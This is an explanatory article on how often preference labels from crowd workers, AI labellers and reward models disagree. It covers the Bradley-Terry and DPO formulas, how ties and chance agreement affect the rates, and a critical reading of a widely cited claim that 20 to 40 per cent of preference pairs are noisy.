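# Disagreement rates in preference labels from crowd workers, AI labellers and reward models

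## What does it mean for a preference label to be wrong?

To create preference data, a labeller, which can be a person or a program, reads a prompt and two candidate answers and marks one answer as better. The prompt, the answers and the mark together form a preference pair. Developers train language models, the programs behind chat assistants, on tens of thousands of these pairs to teach them qualities that nobody knows how to write down as a rule, such as tact or a sense of what a summary can leave out.

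A second labeller who looks at the same pair of answers often picks the other one. In published studies, roughly a fifth to two fifths of labels conflict with some reference judgement. That share may differ from the share of labels that are wrong, because the reference may be an expert, a majority, one other person or an answer key, and some pairs have no better answer.

### How developers collect and use the pairs

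People and models can often tell which of two answers is better even when they could not have written the better one themselves. Lambert describes this as the intuition behind collecting preference labels in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues hired labellers to pick the better of two short summaries of a Reddit post, and released 64,832 comparisons. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic had crowd workers (labellers without screened expertise in the task) choose the more helpful and honest of two replies. Some pairs don't need a human to label them. In mathematics, a developer can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one, and a program can check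 whether every sentence of a poem starts with the letter g.

The form that labellers fill in shapes the data. Some forms offer five points, from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early form had eight points and no midpoint, so labellers had to favour one answer. Developers then usually reduce the rating to chosen or rejected, which makes a slight preference count as much as a strong one. Lambert warns that "chosen" means better than the alternative on offer, so a label can be right even when both answers are false.

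Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual pipeline. A developer first trains the language model on good example answers, then has it write pairs of answers for labellers to compare. From the labels the developer fits a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score. The link between scores and labels is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to one prompt. The chance that a labeller prefers A is the logistic function, σ, of the difference:

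P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The Bradley-Terry model uses the difference between two answers' scores to calculate the probability that a labeller prefers one to the other. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. An answer that leads by one point has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and one that leads by two points has an 88 per cent chance. So at a lead of one point, 27 per cent of labels should go to the lower-scoring answer even if every labeller follows the model exactly. A label for the lower-scoring answer therefore doesn't prove that the labeller made a mistake.

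Fitting a reward model means adjusting its scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the model already scores the better answer two points higher, the penalty is 0.13 with the right label and 2.13 with the label flipped. The slope of the penalty, which determines how strongly a label shifts the scores, is about seven times as steep with the flipped label, so a single wrong label on an easy pair affects the scores much more than a single right one.

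Reinforcement learning comes next. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the language model towards higher scores. Training also penalises the language model for drifting too far from where it started, because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the score of an answer can be written as β log(π(A)/π₀(A)), plus a quantity that is the same for both answers and cancels out. Here π(A) is the probability that the model under training gives to answer A, π₀(A) is the probability under the starting model, and β sets how strongly training keeps the two models close. Substituting this score into the Bradley-Terry formula makes the penalty a function of the language model alone, so a developer can train directly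 on the pairs. As with a reward model, the largest updates come from pairs that the current model orders "incorrectly" according to their labels, including pairs that are mislabelled.

### Four things to hold a label against

To tell whether a preference label is wrong, researchers have to compare it with a reference. They have used another person's label, a majority vote, an expert's choice and a checkable right answer, and the choice greatly affects the disagreement rate. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected about 3,000 votes on answers to 80 questions from 58 labellers, mostly graduate students, whom they count as experts. On first-turn answers, with ties left out, a labeller disagreed with another labeller 19 per cent of the time, with the study's authors 17 per cent, and with the majority of labellers 10 per cent.

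Against another person's label, a disagreement shows that two people chose differently and leaves open which of them, if either, made a mistake.

A majority vote looks more reliable than one person's label, but this is partly due to arithmetic. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, yet two of the three people match the majority. Zheng and colleagues use this example to explain why agreement among individuals is low. Voting filters out isolated mistakes, but it also discards every minority view, whatever the reason for it. If most labellers make the same mistake, that mistake becomes the reference label.

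An expert's choice helps us judge whether a label is wrong to the extent that experts agree with themselves and each other. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary by their own judgement and trained their labellers to match it. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77 ± 2 per cent of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73 ± 4 per cent of the time. A labeller who disagreed with one researcher might well have agreed with another.

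A disagreement rate is an error rate only when there is a right answer to check against, and then only for what the check covers. Checking that a proof is valid, for example, doesn't show whether it is readable. Labellers that match human preferences about equally often can also differ widely in how often they identify the correct answer. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 AI labellers, which are general language models that researchers prompt to say which of two answers is better. Two of them, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.6, matched 84.1 and 84.8 per cent of the human preference labels in MT-Bench, the benchmark built by Zheng and colleagues. On JudgeBench, where the labels record objective correctness, Llama matched 66.4 per cent and Opus 95.6 per cent.

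### Slips, tastes and pairs with no better answer

Suppose a hundred people split evenly over which of two replies is better. Many may have chosen by mistake, because the question was hard or they were tired, and would change their answer on a second look. Or each person might stand by their choice. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about whether gold or silver makes the better gift necklace, with one reply of 356 words and another of 53. Some readers want the detail and others want a quick answer, and neither group is wrong. Or the two replies may be equally good, and people chose arbitrarily because the form had no option for a tie.

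A preference label is wrong if the labeller chose it by mistake. A label that reflects the labeller's taste is wrong only if a developer has decided whose taste counts, and if two responses are equally good, neither choice is wrong. Zhang and colleagues judged that individual preference influenced over 75 per cent of the disagreements they studied, so differences in taste are common.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, propose sorting labelling tasks by how much they depend on the labeller. Counting how often a name occurs in a document has one right answer, and any other answer is a mistake. Spotting sexist language depends on the labeller's own background and, in their view, has no single correct label. Preference pairs fall all along this range, and one dataset can include both a sum with a wrong total and two poems about a goldfish. Strict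 rules can also lead labellers to agree on silly labels. Kraus and Kroll retell a case in which researchers wrote such strict rules for coding violence on television that the coders agreed well but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

The causes of disagreement usually can't be told apart from the labels alone. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved this for anonymous labels under forced choice, where each label comes from an unidentified person who can't choose a tie. An even split could come from people who are uncertain, from two camps with firm opposing preferences, or from people who find the answers equal and pick at random. More labels of the same kind don't help, because all three populations produce the same distribution of votes.

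One remedy is to show the same pair to the same person again. If labellers split into two equal camps with firm preferences, two strangers disagree 50 per cent of the time, but a person's first and second verdicts always match. If everybody is guessing, both disagreement rates are 50 per cent. The gap between the two rates equals half the variance, across people, of their average verdicts (scored +1 for one answer and −1 for the other), so it measures lasting differences in taste. Repeated labels still cannot distinguish guessing on a hard pair from choosing at random between equally good answers. For that, labellers need a way to say that neither answer is better. Saravanan and colleagues tested the theory only on synthetic data, but the identities follow from short algebra and don't depend on the simulations.

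### Ties and lucky agreement

When a form offers a tie, researchers can count "equally good" as a third answer or drop those verdicts before computing agreement. Zheng and colleagues report agreement both ways. Two human labellers agreed on 63 per cent of first-turn comparisons when a tie counted as an answer, and on 81 per cent when only outright preferences counted. The same votes therefore give a disagreement rate of 37 or 19 per cent, depending on how ties are handled.

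The three-answer figure covers 721 comparisons and the two-answer figure covers 479. If the smaller set lies inside the larger one, the two people disagreed on about 267 comparisons and picked opposite answers on only about 91 of them. In the other two thirds of these disagreements, one person chose a tie and the other preferred an answer, so the difference between the two figures comes from ties. Opposite answers make up about 13 per cent of all 721 comparisons, and that rate would be just as defensible to report. The instructions probably mattered too, since the form asked people to use the tie button sparingly.

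Part of any agreement is luck. Labellers who choose at random between two answers agree half the time, and with three verdicts in equal use they agree a third of the time. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 0 when labellers do no better than chance and 1 when they always agree. For the votes on MT-Bench:

- two answers: (0.81 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.62
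- three answers: (0.63 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.45

Correcting for chance agreement hardly narrows the gap between the tie rules, so chance explains little of it. The gap is mostly due to people finding it hard to agree on where "slightly better" ends and "equal" begins. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a common rule of thumb that values above 0.6 are acceptable, which these labellers meet under only one of the two tie rules.

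Chance agreement, for kappa, is calculated by multiplying the two labellers' shares for each verdict and adding the products. If both call 20 per cent of pairs ties and split the rest evenly, chance agreement is 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.36. It is much higher when one verdict dominates. If both labellers choose the first answer 95 per cent of the time and the second otherwise, chance agreement is 0.905, and an observed agreement of 93 per cent gives a kappa of only about 0.26. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out for this reason, because its validation sets are deliberately lopsided. In ordinary preference data, shuffling the order of the answers mostly avoids the problem by keeping the shares near one half.

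Comparing figures that treat ties differently causes a less obvious confusion. Norman and colleagues report that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeds kappa by 34 to 41 points for every AI labeller they tested, and they attribute the gap to chance agreement. But 85 per cent agreement with a chance level of one third gives a kappa of about 0.78, and they report 0.48. Their raw figure leaves out pairs that humans called ties, while the kappa seems to include them. If so, much of the gap comes from the ties.

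### From disagreement to error

Suppose now that every pair has a better answer. One labeller misses it on a share a of pairs and another on a share b, and their misses are independent: knowing that one has slipped on a pair does not change the odds for the other. With two answers to choose from, two correct labellers agree, and so do two mistaken ones. They disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. That happens on a(1 − b) of pairs through the first labeller's mistakes and on b(1 − a) through the second's, so the disagreement rate d is

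d = a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)

This is a special case of a standard relation for imperfect measurements. Medical statisticians use the relation to estimate how common a disease is from a fallible test, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI labellers.

If both labellers are equally good, with error rate e, the formula becomes d = 2e(1 − e), and solving for e gives

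e = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2

The human labellers on MT-Bench disagreed on 19 per cent of untied pairs, so each would be wrong on about 10.6 per cent, which is (1 − √0.62)/2. The researchers in the summarisation study disagreed 27 per cent of the time, so each would be wrong about 16 per cent of the time. The error rate is a little over half the disagreement rate because each disagreement contains one wrong label and one right one.

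A disagreement rate alone is not enough to test the assumption that both labellers are equally skilled. A rate of 19 per cent would also result if one labeller were perfect and the other erred on 19 per cent of pairs. If one labeller's error rate, a, is known from elsewhere, the other's is b = (d − a) / (1 − 2a), where d is the disagreement rate. If the summarisation researchers were wrong on 16 per cent of pairs, their hired labellers, who disagreed with them on 23 per cent, would be wrong on only about 10 per cent. It would be odd if the labellers were better at the task than the people who defined it. The margins of error are wide enough to explain this result, but it shows how much a conclusion can depend on a small difference in agreement.

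The more serious trouble is independence. Without it, one identity still holds for two labellers and two answers:

average error rate = d/2 + share of pairs on which both are wrong

When two labellers compare the same pair of responses, their average error rate is half their disagreement rate plus the rate at which both are wrong. The disagreement rate gives only the first term, which is 9.5 percentage points when they disagree on 19 per cent of comparisons. The second term is a guess. If the labellers err independently and equally often, each is wrong 10.6 per cent of the time, and the second term is 0.106 × 0.106, or about 1.1 points.

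If two labellers tend to err on the same pairs, an estimate that assumes independent errors will be too low. For example, a long, confident, mistaken answer might fool both labellers on 10 per cent of pairs, while their errors on the rest are independent. To disagree on 19 per cent of all pairs, each must then be wrong on about 12 per cent of the remaining pairs. Each labeller's total error rate is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.12, or about 21 per cent, roughly twice the 11 per cent that the same disagreement rate would imply if all errors were independent. Shared difficulty has the same effect. If both labellers guess at random on 38 per cent of pairs and are right on the others, they disagree on 19 per cent of all pairs and each is wrong on 19 per cent.

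If the 38 per cent are pairs in which neither answer is better, the labellers still disagree on 19 per cent, but they have made no mistakes.

| Assumption | Error rate at 19% disagreement | Error rate at 27% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| All disagreement comes from coin-flips on equally good answers | 0% | 0% |
| Equal, independent labellers | 10.6% | 16% |
| Both guess on the hard pairs and are right on the rest | 19% | 27% |
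| Both fooled on one pair in ten, independent on the rest | 21% | 27% |

AI labellers can share biases. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and padded each with a reworded copy of the list that added no new information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 91.3 per cent of the time. On ordinary chat data, the same two models agreed with each other on 96 per cent of untied votes, but with people on only 83 and 84 per cent. Given 96 per cent agreement, the formula puts each model's error rate at just 2 per cent, which would put the human error rate at about 15 per cent. But the padding test suggests that the models agreed so often partly because they made the same mistakes.

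Those models date from 2023. In 2026, Norman and colleagues tested 21 labellers under a single prompt and found almost no preference for length. Other biases have lasted longer. Qwen 3 8B was one of the most repeatable labellers in their study, but also the one most affected by which answer came first. Asking such a labeller again gives the same verdict and no new information about whether it is right.

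Adding labellers reduces errors only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If three labellers each get 10.6 per cent of pairs wrong, independently of one another, their majority vote is wrong on about 3 per cent. If all the labellers get the same tenth of the pairs wrong, the majority vote is wrong on at least 10 per cent, even with three hundred labellers. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of human preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, found that the pooled votes of eight AI labellers still did worse than one small model trained on human preferences.

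## Where does the figure of 20 to 40 per cent noisy pairs come from?

The figure comes from a table of ten rows. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, the Google researchers Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) set out to measure how much noisy labels harm a language model. They started from an estimate that 20 to 40 per cent of the preference pairs developers train on are noisy, meaning that they disagree with a ground truth such as a domain expert's preference. They took the rates from earlier studies.

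The table below repeats their entries and adds a column on what each one compares. "Constitutional AI" is their heading for AI labellers. TL;DR is the collection of Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues released, and Chatbot Arena is a public website where people vote on answers from two anonymous chatbots.

| Labeller, as listed | Dataset | "Noise" (%) | What the figure compares |
|---|---|---|---|
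| Human | MT-Bench | 19–37 | One labeller, usually a graduate student, with another; ties dropped (19) or counted (37) |
| Constitutional AI | MT-Bench | 15–34 | GPT-4 with the same people; ties dropped (15) or counted (34) |
| Constitutional AI | TL;DR | 22 | Google's PaLM 2 with one person's label, on high-confidence pairs only |
| Constitutional AI | Chatbot Arena | 22–36 | GPT-4 with members of the public; ties counted (36), source of the 22 unknown |
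| Constitutional AI | Anthropic Helpful and Harmless | 27.9–30.9 | PaLM 2 with one person's label; harmlessness (27.9), helpfulness (30.9) |
| Constitutional AI | Meta Helpfulness and Safety | 41.4–41.9 | GPT-4 with Meta's labellers; helpfulness (41.4), safety (41.9) |
| Reward models | TL;DR | 21.3–27 | Trained models with human labels, from two studies |
| Reward models | Stanford Human Preferences | 26.3 | A trained model with human preferences |
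| Reward models | Meta Helpfulness and Safety | 35.5–36.8 | Meta's reward models with Meta's labellers; safety (35.5), helpfulness (36.8) |
| Reward models | WebGPT | 34.8 | A trained model with human preferences |

Thirteen of the 17 figures are 100 minus an agreement rate or an accuracy that other researchers reported. For example, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) found in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that PaLM 2's labels matched human labels on 78.0 per cent of summary pairs, which Gao and colleagues converted to 22 per cent noise. Gao and colleagues credit three more figures to Munos and colleagues (21.3) and to Cui and colleagues (26.3 and 34.8), which would correspond to accuracies of 78.7, 73.7 and 65.2 per cent if they were calculated the same way. The last figure, 22 for Chatbot Arena, doesn't match any agreement rate in the study they cite for it.

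One of the 13 figures, the 27 per cent listed under "reward models", was subtracted correctly but comes from the wrong model. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) trained two models on the TL;DR labels in *SLiC-HF*. The first takes both summaries together and picks the better one. It matched 73.23 per cent of held-out human labels, which gives the 27. The second, the actual reward model, scores one summary at a time and matched 71.34 per cent, which would give 29.

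The ranges also mean different things from row to row. The two ends come from two ways of counting ties on MT-Bench, two tasks on Anthropic's data, and two research groups' models on TL;DR. Both ends of "19–37" come from one set of votes, so its being wider than "27.9–30.9" doesn't mean that the quantity is more uncertain.

### The MT-Bench rows

Gao and colleagues write that, according to Zheng and colleagues, 19 to 37 per cent of the preferences that crowd workers provide are noisy. But Zheng and colleagues reported agreement, not noise, and they didn't use crowd workers on MT-Bench. Their labellers were mostly graduate students from more than ten universities, whom they considered more skilled than average crowd workers. Each was paid $20 for judging 20 questions, or around $35 an hour. Labellers could skip up to five questions if they felt unsure, and could look at a reference solution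 for some mathematics and reasoning questions. These conditions are better than those in much preference labelling. Theirs is also the only row in the compilation with a human labeller.

Two of these labellers disagreed about answers to an opening question 19 per cent of the time with ties dropped, and 37 per cent with ties counted. Neither rate was measured against a ground truth. If the labellers are equally good and make independent mistakes, a disagreement rate of 19 per cent corresponds to an error rate of about 11 per cent for each.

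MT-Bench also has a follow-up question for every opening one, and Zheng and colleagues checked the same labellers against several references. The choice of reference and question changes the disagreement rate considerably (all figures in per cent):

| Labeller checked against | Opening question, ties dropped | Opening question, ties counted | Follow-up, ties dropped | Follow-up, ties counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
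| Another labeller | 19 | 37 | 18 | 33 |
| One of the study's authors | 17 | 35 | 14 | 32 |
| The majority of labellers | 10 | 19 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-4, comparing the two answers | 15 | 34 | 15 | 34 |
| GPT-4, scoring each answer separately | 15 | 40 | 16 | 41 |

The study's authors are the closest match to the domain experts in Gao and colleagues' definition. If they are the reference, the range for opening questions becomes 17 to 35 per cent. But the authors also disagreed among themselves, on 13 per cent of 31 opening-question comparisons with ties dropped and 31 per cent of 49 with ties counted. With so few comparisons, both rates could easily be several points off.

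Each entry in the majority row is half the entry for another labeller, to within rounding. Small groups of voters produce this result automatically, however careful the voters are. If two people vote and split, there is no majority, and Zheng and colleagues credit each with half an agreement. A two-to-one split among three voters also halves the rate. The groups do seem to have been this small, because on opening questions Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4 with 1,343 individual votes but only 821 majority verdicts, or about 1.6 votes per verdict. The 10 per cent is therefore the 19 per cent halved, and it can't serve as a separate, lower estimate of noise.

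One part of the study provides some evidence about mistakes. When labellers' votes differed from GPT-4's, they saw GPT-4's explanation and judged whether it was reasonable. They called it reasonable in 75 per cent of these cases and were willing to change their own vote in 34 per cent. Since votes differed from GPT-4's about 34 per cent of the time with ties counted, labellers would have changed roughly 12 per cent of all their votes (0.34 × 0.34). This is close to the 11 per cent above, but probably by coincidence, because the two calculations treat ties differently. It is also an unreliable measure of error, because a fluent explanation may have persuaded some labellers to abandon a sound choice, and labellers saw no argument against the votes on which GPT-4 agreed with them.

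### GPT-4 without a constitution

In the second row, the labeller is GPT-4 and the reference is the same group of people. Gao and colleagues list this row under "Constitutional AI", a name that properly belongs to a method in which an AI labeller applies a constitution, a written list of principles. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 an ordinary judging prompt, which asked it to act as an impartial judge, to consider factors such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and to ignore the order and length of the answers. The human labellers read almost the same instructions, so if the prompt counted as a constitution, the human row would be constitutional too.

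The other rows under that heading have the same problem. Lee and colleagues got both of their Anthropic figures by essentially asking the model which response was better, and GPT-4 judged Meta's pairs after a one-line request to choose the best answer. Gao and colleagues seem to have used "Constitutional AI" loosely to mean any AI labeller. Readers who take the heading literally would think that labels made with a constitution are wrong 15 to 42 per cent of the time, but none of these experiments tested that.

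The upper end of the range, 34 per cent, also includes cases in which GPT-4's verdict changed with the order of the answers. Zheng and colleagues had it judge every pair in both orders and recorded a win only if the same answer won both times. They recorded contradictory verdicts as ties. If a person preferred one answer and GPT-4 gave contradictory verdicts, the comparison therefore counted as a disagreement, even though one of those verdicts matched the person's. This rule makes sense for a benchmark, where a false win is worse than a missed one, but it raises the disagreement rate when ties are included.

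### The Chatbot Arena row

Visitors to Chatbot Arena ask their own question, read replies from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. They are unpaid and don't have to register. Zheng and colleagues sampled about 3,000 of these votes, from 2,114 IP addresses, and had GPT-4 judge the same pairs. GPT-4 matched the human vote 64 per cent of the time with ties counted and 87 per cent with ties dropped. That makes the disagreement rates 36 and 13 per cent, but Gao and colleagues give the range as 22 to 36 per cent.

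The source of the 22 per cent disagreement rate cannot be found. It would require an agreement rate of 78 per cent, which does not appear in the agreement tables that Zheng and colleagues published in the December 2023 version of their paper. An earlier draft may have had different numbers. An appendix gives GPT-4's agreement with Arena voters as 66 per cent, while the main table gives 64, which suggests that at least one figure changed. Alternatively, the 22 may have been copied by mistake from the row directly above it in the compilation, which lists a rate of 22 for TL;DR. The published tables support a disagreement range of 13 to 36 per cent.

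The choice of GPT-4 also affects the disagreement rate. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Claude on the Arena votes too, and these models disagreed with people 46 and 47 per cent of the time when ties were counted. With ties dropped, all three models had similar rates. The two weaker models recorded more ties because they gave contradictory verdicts more often when the order of the answers changed.

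Arena voters are the only people in Zheng and colleagues' study who resemble crowd workers, since nobody screened them for skill. In this row, though, their votes are the reference against which GPT-4's labels are tested. The study includes no rate of disagreement among Arena voters, because each visitor asks a different question and a second person seldom votes on the same pair.

### What the rates would be without a tie option

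Gao and colleagues study binary preferences, where the labeller has to pick one answer, and they note that ties are usually not allowed when people judge text. But the upper ends of three of their ranges (37, 34 and 36) exist only because a tie counted as an answer, so these figures don't describe the kind of data the compilation is about.

The lower ends don't describe it either. Dropping ties removes the pairs that people found hardest to separate, while a form without a tie button would keep them and collect a label for each. A rough estimate for such a form is possible if one assumes that anybody who voted for a tie would otherwise have picked at random. Two judges would then disagree on half of the comparisons in which at least one of them had called a tie:

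forced-choice disagreement ≈ (opposite choices + ½ × comparisons with a tie) / all comparisons

Of the 721 comparisons between two human labellers on opening questions, about 91 were opposite choices and 242 involved at least one tie, so the estimate is (91 + 121)/721, or 29 per cent. The same calculation works for the two GPT-4 rows, again assuming that the comparisons without ties are a subset of all the comparisons:

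| Comparison | Ties dropped | Ties counted | Estimate for forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, labeller with labeller | 19% | 37% | 29% |
| MT-Bench, GPT-4 with labeller | 15% | 34% | 28% |
| Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 with voter | 13% | 36% | 27% |

The estimates are probably somewhat high, because people who call a tie often have a slight preference, and the other judge may share it. Still, the three wide ranges have been replaced by three similar numbers. These are also close to the 28 and 31 per cent that Lee and colleagues measured on Anthropic's chat pairs, where labellers could not call a tie. Much of the apparent spread among these rows therefore comes from how ties are handled. Meta's pairs, at about 41 per cent, remain an outlier.

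### Human labels as both noise and truth

The compilation treats human labels on MT-Bench inconsistently. Its first row counts 19 to 37 per cent of them as noisy, but its second row takes the same labels as the ground truth and counts GPT-4 as noisy wherever it disagrees with them. If each person is wrong on about 11 per cent of untied pairs, GPT-4 must be right in some of its disagreements with people. If GPT-4 and people make mistakes independently, the 15 per cent disagreement rate would put GPT-4's error rate under 6 per cent, though shared mistakes could make it much higher.

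Every row after the first has this reversal, treating human preferences as correct and a model's departures from them as noise. That is a reasonable test of how well a reward model has learned to predict its labellers, but it doesn't measure disagreement with domain experts, because the reference labels are the everyday kind whose quality is in question. On this measure, a reward model that copied its labellers' mistakes would appear less noisy than one that corrected them.

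The compilation has no entry for the human labels in any dataset that developers train on. TL;DR and Anthropic's pairs appear in it, but only as labels assumed correct when researchers checked a model. The single human row comes from an 80-question benchmark. Three more rows use GPT-4 verdicts, which researchers also collected for evaluation and didn't use as training labels. In their abstract, Gao and colleagues nonetheless apply the 20 to 40 per cent figure to preference pairs "used in GLM alignment", where GLM stands for generative language model.

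None of this undermines their experiments. They treated the scores of a large reward model as the truth and made labels disagree with those scores at chosen rates from 5 to 50 per cent, so they knew exactly how much noise each training run contained. The compilation matters only for judging which of those rates are realistic. If the true error rate in a human-labelled dataset is nearer 10 per cent than 40, the results from the less noisy runs apply.

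### How later papers use the figure

Later work has tended to treat disagreement as evidence of mistakes. *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences* (Kong, Xu and colleagues) defines noisy preferences as responses "mistakenly labelled as chosen or rejected". That definition suits a method that corrects labels, but it is narrower than disagreement, which also includes differences of taste and pairs where neither response is better.

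Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, go further. They cite both Zheng and colleagues and Gao and colleagues as evidence that human feedback is noisy, and then describe the noise as corruption from outside, such as a distracted labeller or somebody who maliciously alters the data. Their model of labelling has two stages. A person first prefers an answer with the probability p that the Bradley-Terry formula gives. Then the label flips with a probability ε that depends on the pair. The chance that the recorded label favours the answer is

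(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

In this model, people can disagree often even when no labels have been flipped. If ε is zero, two people labelling the same pair choose different answers with probability 2p(1 − p). When the better answer leads by one point, p is 0.73 and they disagree 39 per cent of the time. When it leads by two points, p is 0.88 and they disagree 21 per cent of the time. Labels that haven't been flipped can therefore produce almost exactly the 20 to 40 per cent range. Detecting flipping in the sense of Xu and colleagues requires knowing how close the answers were, and disagreement rates like those of Zheng and colleagues don't contain that information.

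Xu and colleagues also repeat the best-known result of the training experiments, that flipping 10 per cent more of the labels can lower performance by 30 per cent. Gao and colleagues saw drops of that size only when more than 40 per cent of the labels were already wrong, so this figure is also missing a condition.

A fair replacement for the claim that "20 to 40 per cent of preference pairs are noisy" has to specify who or what labelled the pairs, what those labels were compared with, and how ties were handled. For the studies in this compilation, the replacement might be that, where ties were impossible or left out, AI labellers and reward models contradicted human preferences on 13 to 42 per cent of pairs, and labellers who were mostly graduate students contradicted one another on 18 or 19 per cent.

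## How often do crowd workers disagree with experts?

When people have to choose between two answers, ordinary labellers disagree with experts on roughly 17 to 37 per cent of pairs, and experts working separately disagree with each other on 10 to 27 per cent. Most of these rates come from developers who checked their own labellers, so they describe the kind of training data that Gao and colleagues' compilation leaves out.

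"Expert" means something different in nearly every study. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the experts are the researchers who decided what labellers should look for. For Chatbot Arena they are graduate students using a search engine, and in the MultiPref dataset they are labellers who passed a screening. A fact-checker's label comes closer to testing whether an answer is true than a researcher's label, which shows what the developer wanted.

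### Summaries of Reddit posts

OpenAI's first labellers mostly disagreed with its researchers. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked labellers from the company Scale AI to pick the best of four summaries of a Reddit post. Two of the authors then labelled a sample of 100 queries that five labellers had already answered. An author and a labeller picked the same summary 38 ± 5 per cent of the time, when random picks would match 25 per cent of the time. Two labellers matched 46 ± 2 per cent of the time, and two authors 61 ± 5 per cent. (The paper's main text gives 46 per cent for authors with labellers, but its detailed table gives that figure for labellers with each other.)

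The labellers agreed with one another more than with Ziegler and colleagues, which suggests that they shared a standard the researchers didn't have in mind. Copying probably explains this. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and a sentence copied from the post is accurate and quick to check. Labellers preferred summaries that copied whole sentences to summaries that people had written, and the trained models became what the researchers call "smart copiers". A majority vote might well have kept this preference, since many labellers seem to have shared it.

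For the follow-up study, Stiennon and colleagues managed their labellers much more closely. New labellers had paid training that showed them which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. They also answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room, and later fired the weakest labellers. After this, labellers disagreed with researchers on 23 per cent of pairs.

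Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, allows a rough comparison between choosing from four summaries and choosing from two:

| Who is compared | 2019: agreement, best of four | 2019: kappa | 2020: agreement, best of two | 2020: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher with researcher | 61% | 0.48 | 73% | 0.46 |
| Labeller with labeller | 46% | 0.28 | 72% | 0.44 |
| Labeller with researcher | 38% | 0.17 | 77% | 0.54 |

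The researchers agreed with each other about as well in both studies, but the labellers' agreement with the researchers roughly tripled. The comparison isn't exact because the summaries came from different models, but a change this large suggests that how much crowd workers disagree with experts depends heavily on how a developer selects and trains its labellers.

The labellers' lead over the researchers in the last column is within the margin of error. OpenAI had also kept labellers because they agreed with researchers, while the researchers had not been selected that way. The 77 per cent covers only pairs in which one particular model wrote both summaries, because the researchers had labelled the most pairs of that kind. For the whole training corpus, Stiennon and colleagues estimate agreement at 73 ± 3 per cent, after weighting each labeller by the number of labels they supplied. The disagreement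 rate is therefore about 27 per cent, the same as between two researchers. All these figures exclude pairs on which either person was indifferent.

Disagreement with researchers varied around the average, from about 15 per cent for the most proficient labellers on the easiest comparisons to about 35 per cent for the least proficient on the hardest.

Labellers and researchers seem to share a common view on most pairs. On pairs with enough labels, a single labeller matched the researchers 72 per cent of the time, while the majority choice of three labellers matched them 77 per cent of the time. If people disagreed only because they were choosing at random between equally good summaries, taking the majority wouldn't have helped, because the majority of three random choices is also random. If instead each person departs from a common view on about 17 per cent of pairs, independently of the others,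 the majority should match a researcher 78 per cent of the time, close to the observed 77. These departures could be either mistakes or minority tastes.

### Web answers and chat

Labellers did about as well on a more demanding task. For *WebGPT* (2021), a model that answers questions by searching the web, OpenAI hired 56 contractors, most with a university degree. They spent about ten minutes on each comparison and could mark, claim by claim, how well an answer's references supported it. The researchers completed about 100 of the same tasks. The contractors disagreed with the researchers 26 per cent of the time and with one another 27 per cent of the time.

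When one label was a tie and the other a preference, these figures counted the pair as half an agreement, so they are comparable with the forced-choice estimate of 29 per cent for labellers on MT-Bench.

Anthropic's crowd workers disagreed with its researchers much more often. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that they agreed on average about 63 per cent of the time on some 320 pairs, a disagreement rate of about 37 per cent. Anthropic picked its workers for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. It didn't filter them by agreement with researchers, and it largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" mean. Anthropic hoped that a larger and more diverse set of labels would be as useful as a smaller set with more checking.

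Anthropic dropped every pair on which the worker expressed only the weakest available preference, so ties can't explain the high disagreement rate. The sample may explain part of it. With 320 pairs, chance alone could put the rate about five points too high or too low. Anthropic's reward model also predicted the workers' labels several points less accurately on this sample than on the full test set, so the researchers suspected it was a poor sample.

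Some disagreements were plain mistakes by crowd workers. They often preferred answers containing web addresses that didn't work, even though Anthropic had told them that "lying isn't helpful". In other cases the researcher may have been wrong, because the crowd worker wrote the question and knew what they wanted, while a researcher labelling the pair later had only the transcript.

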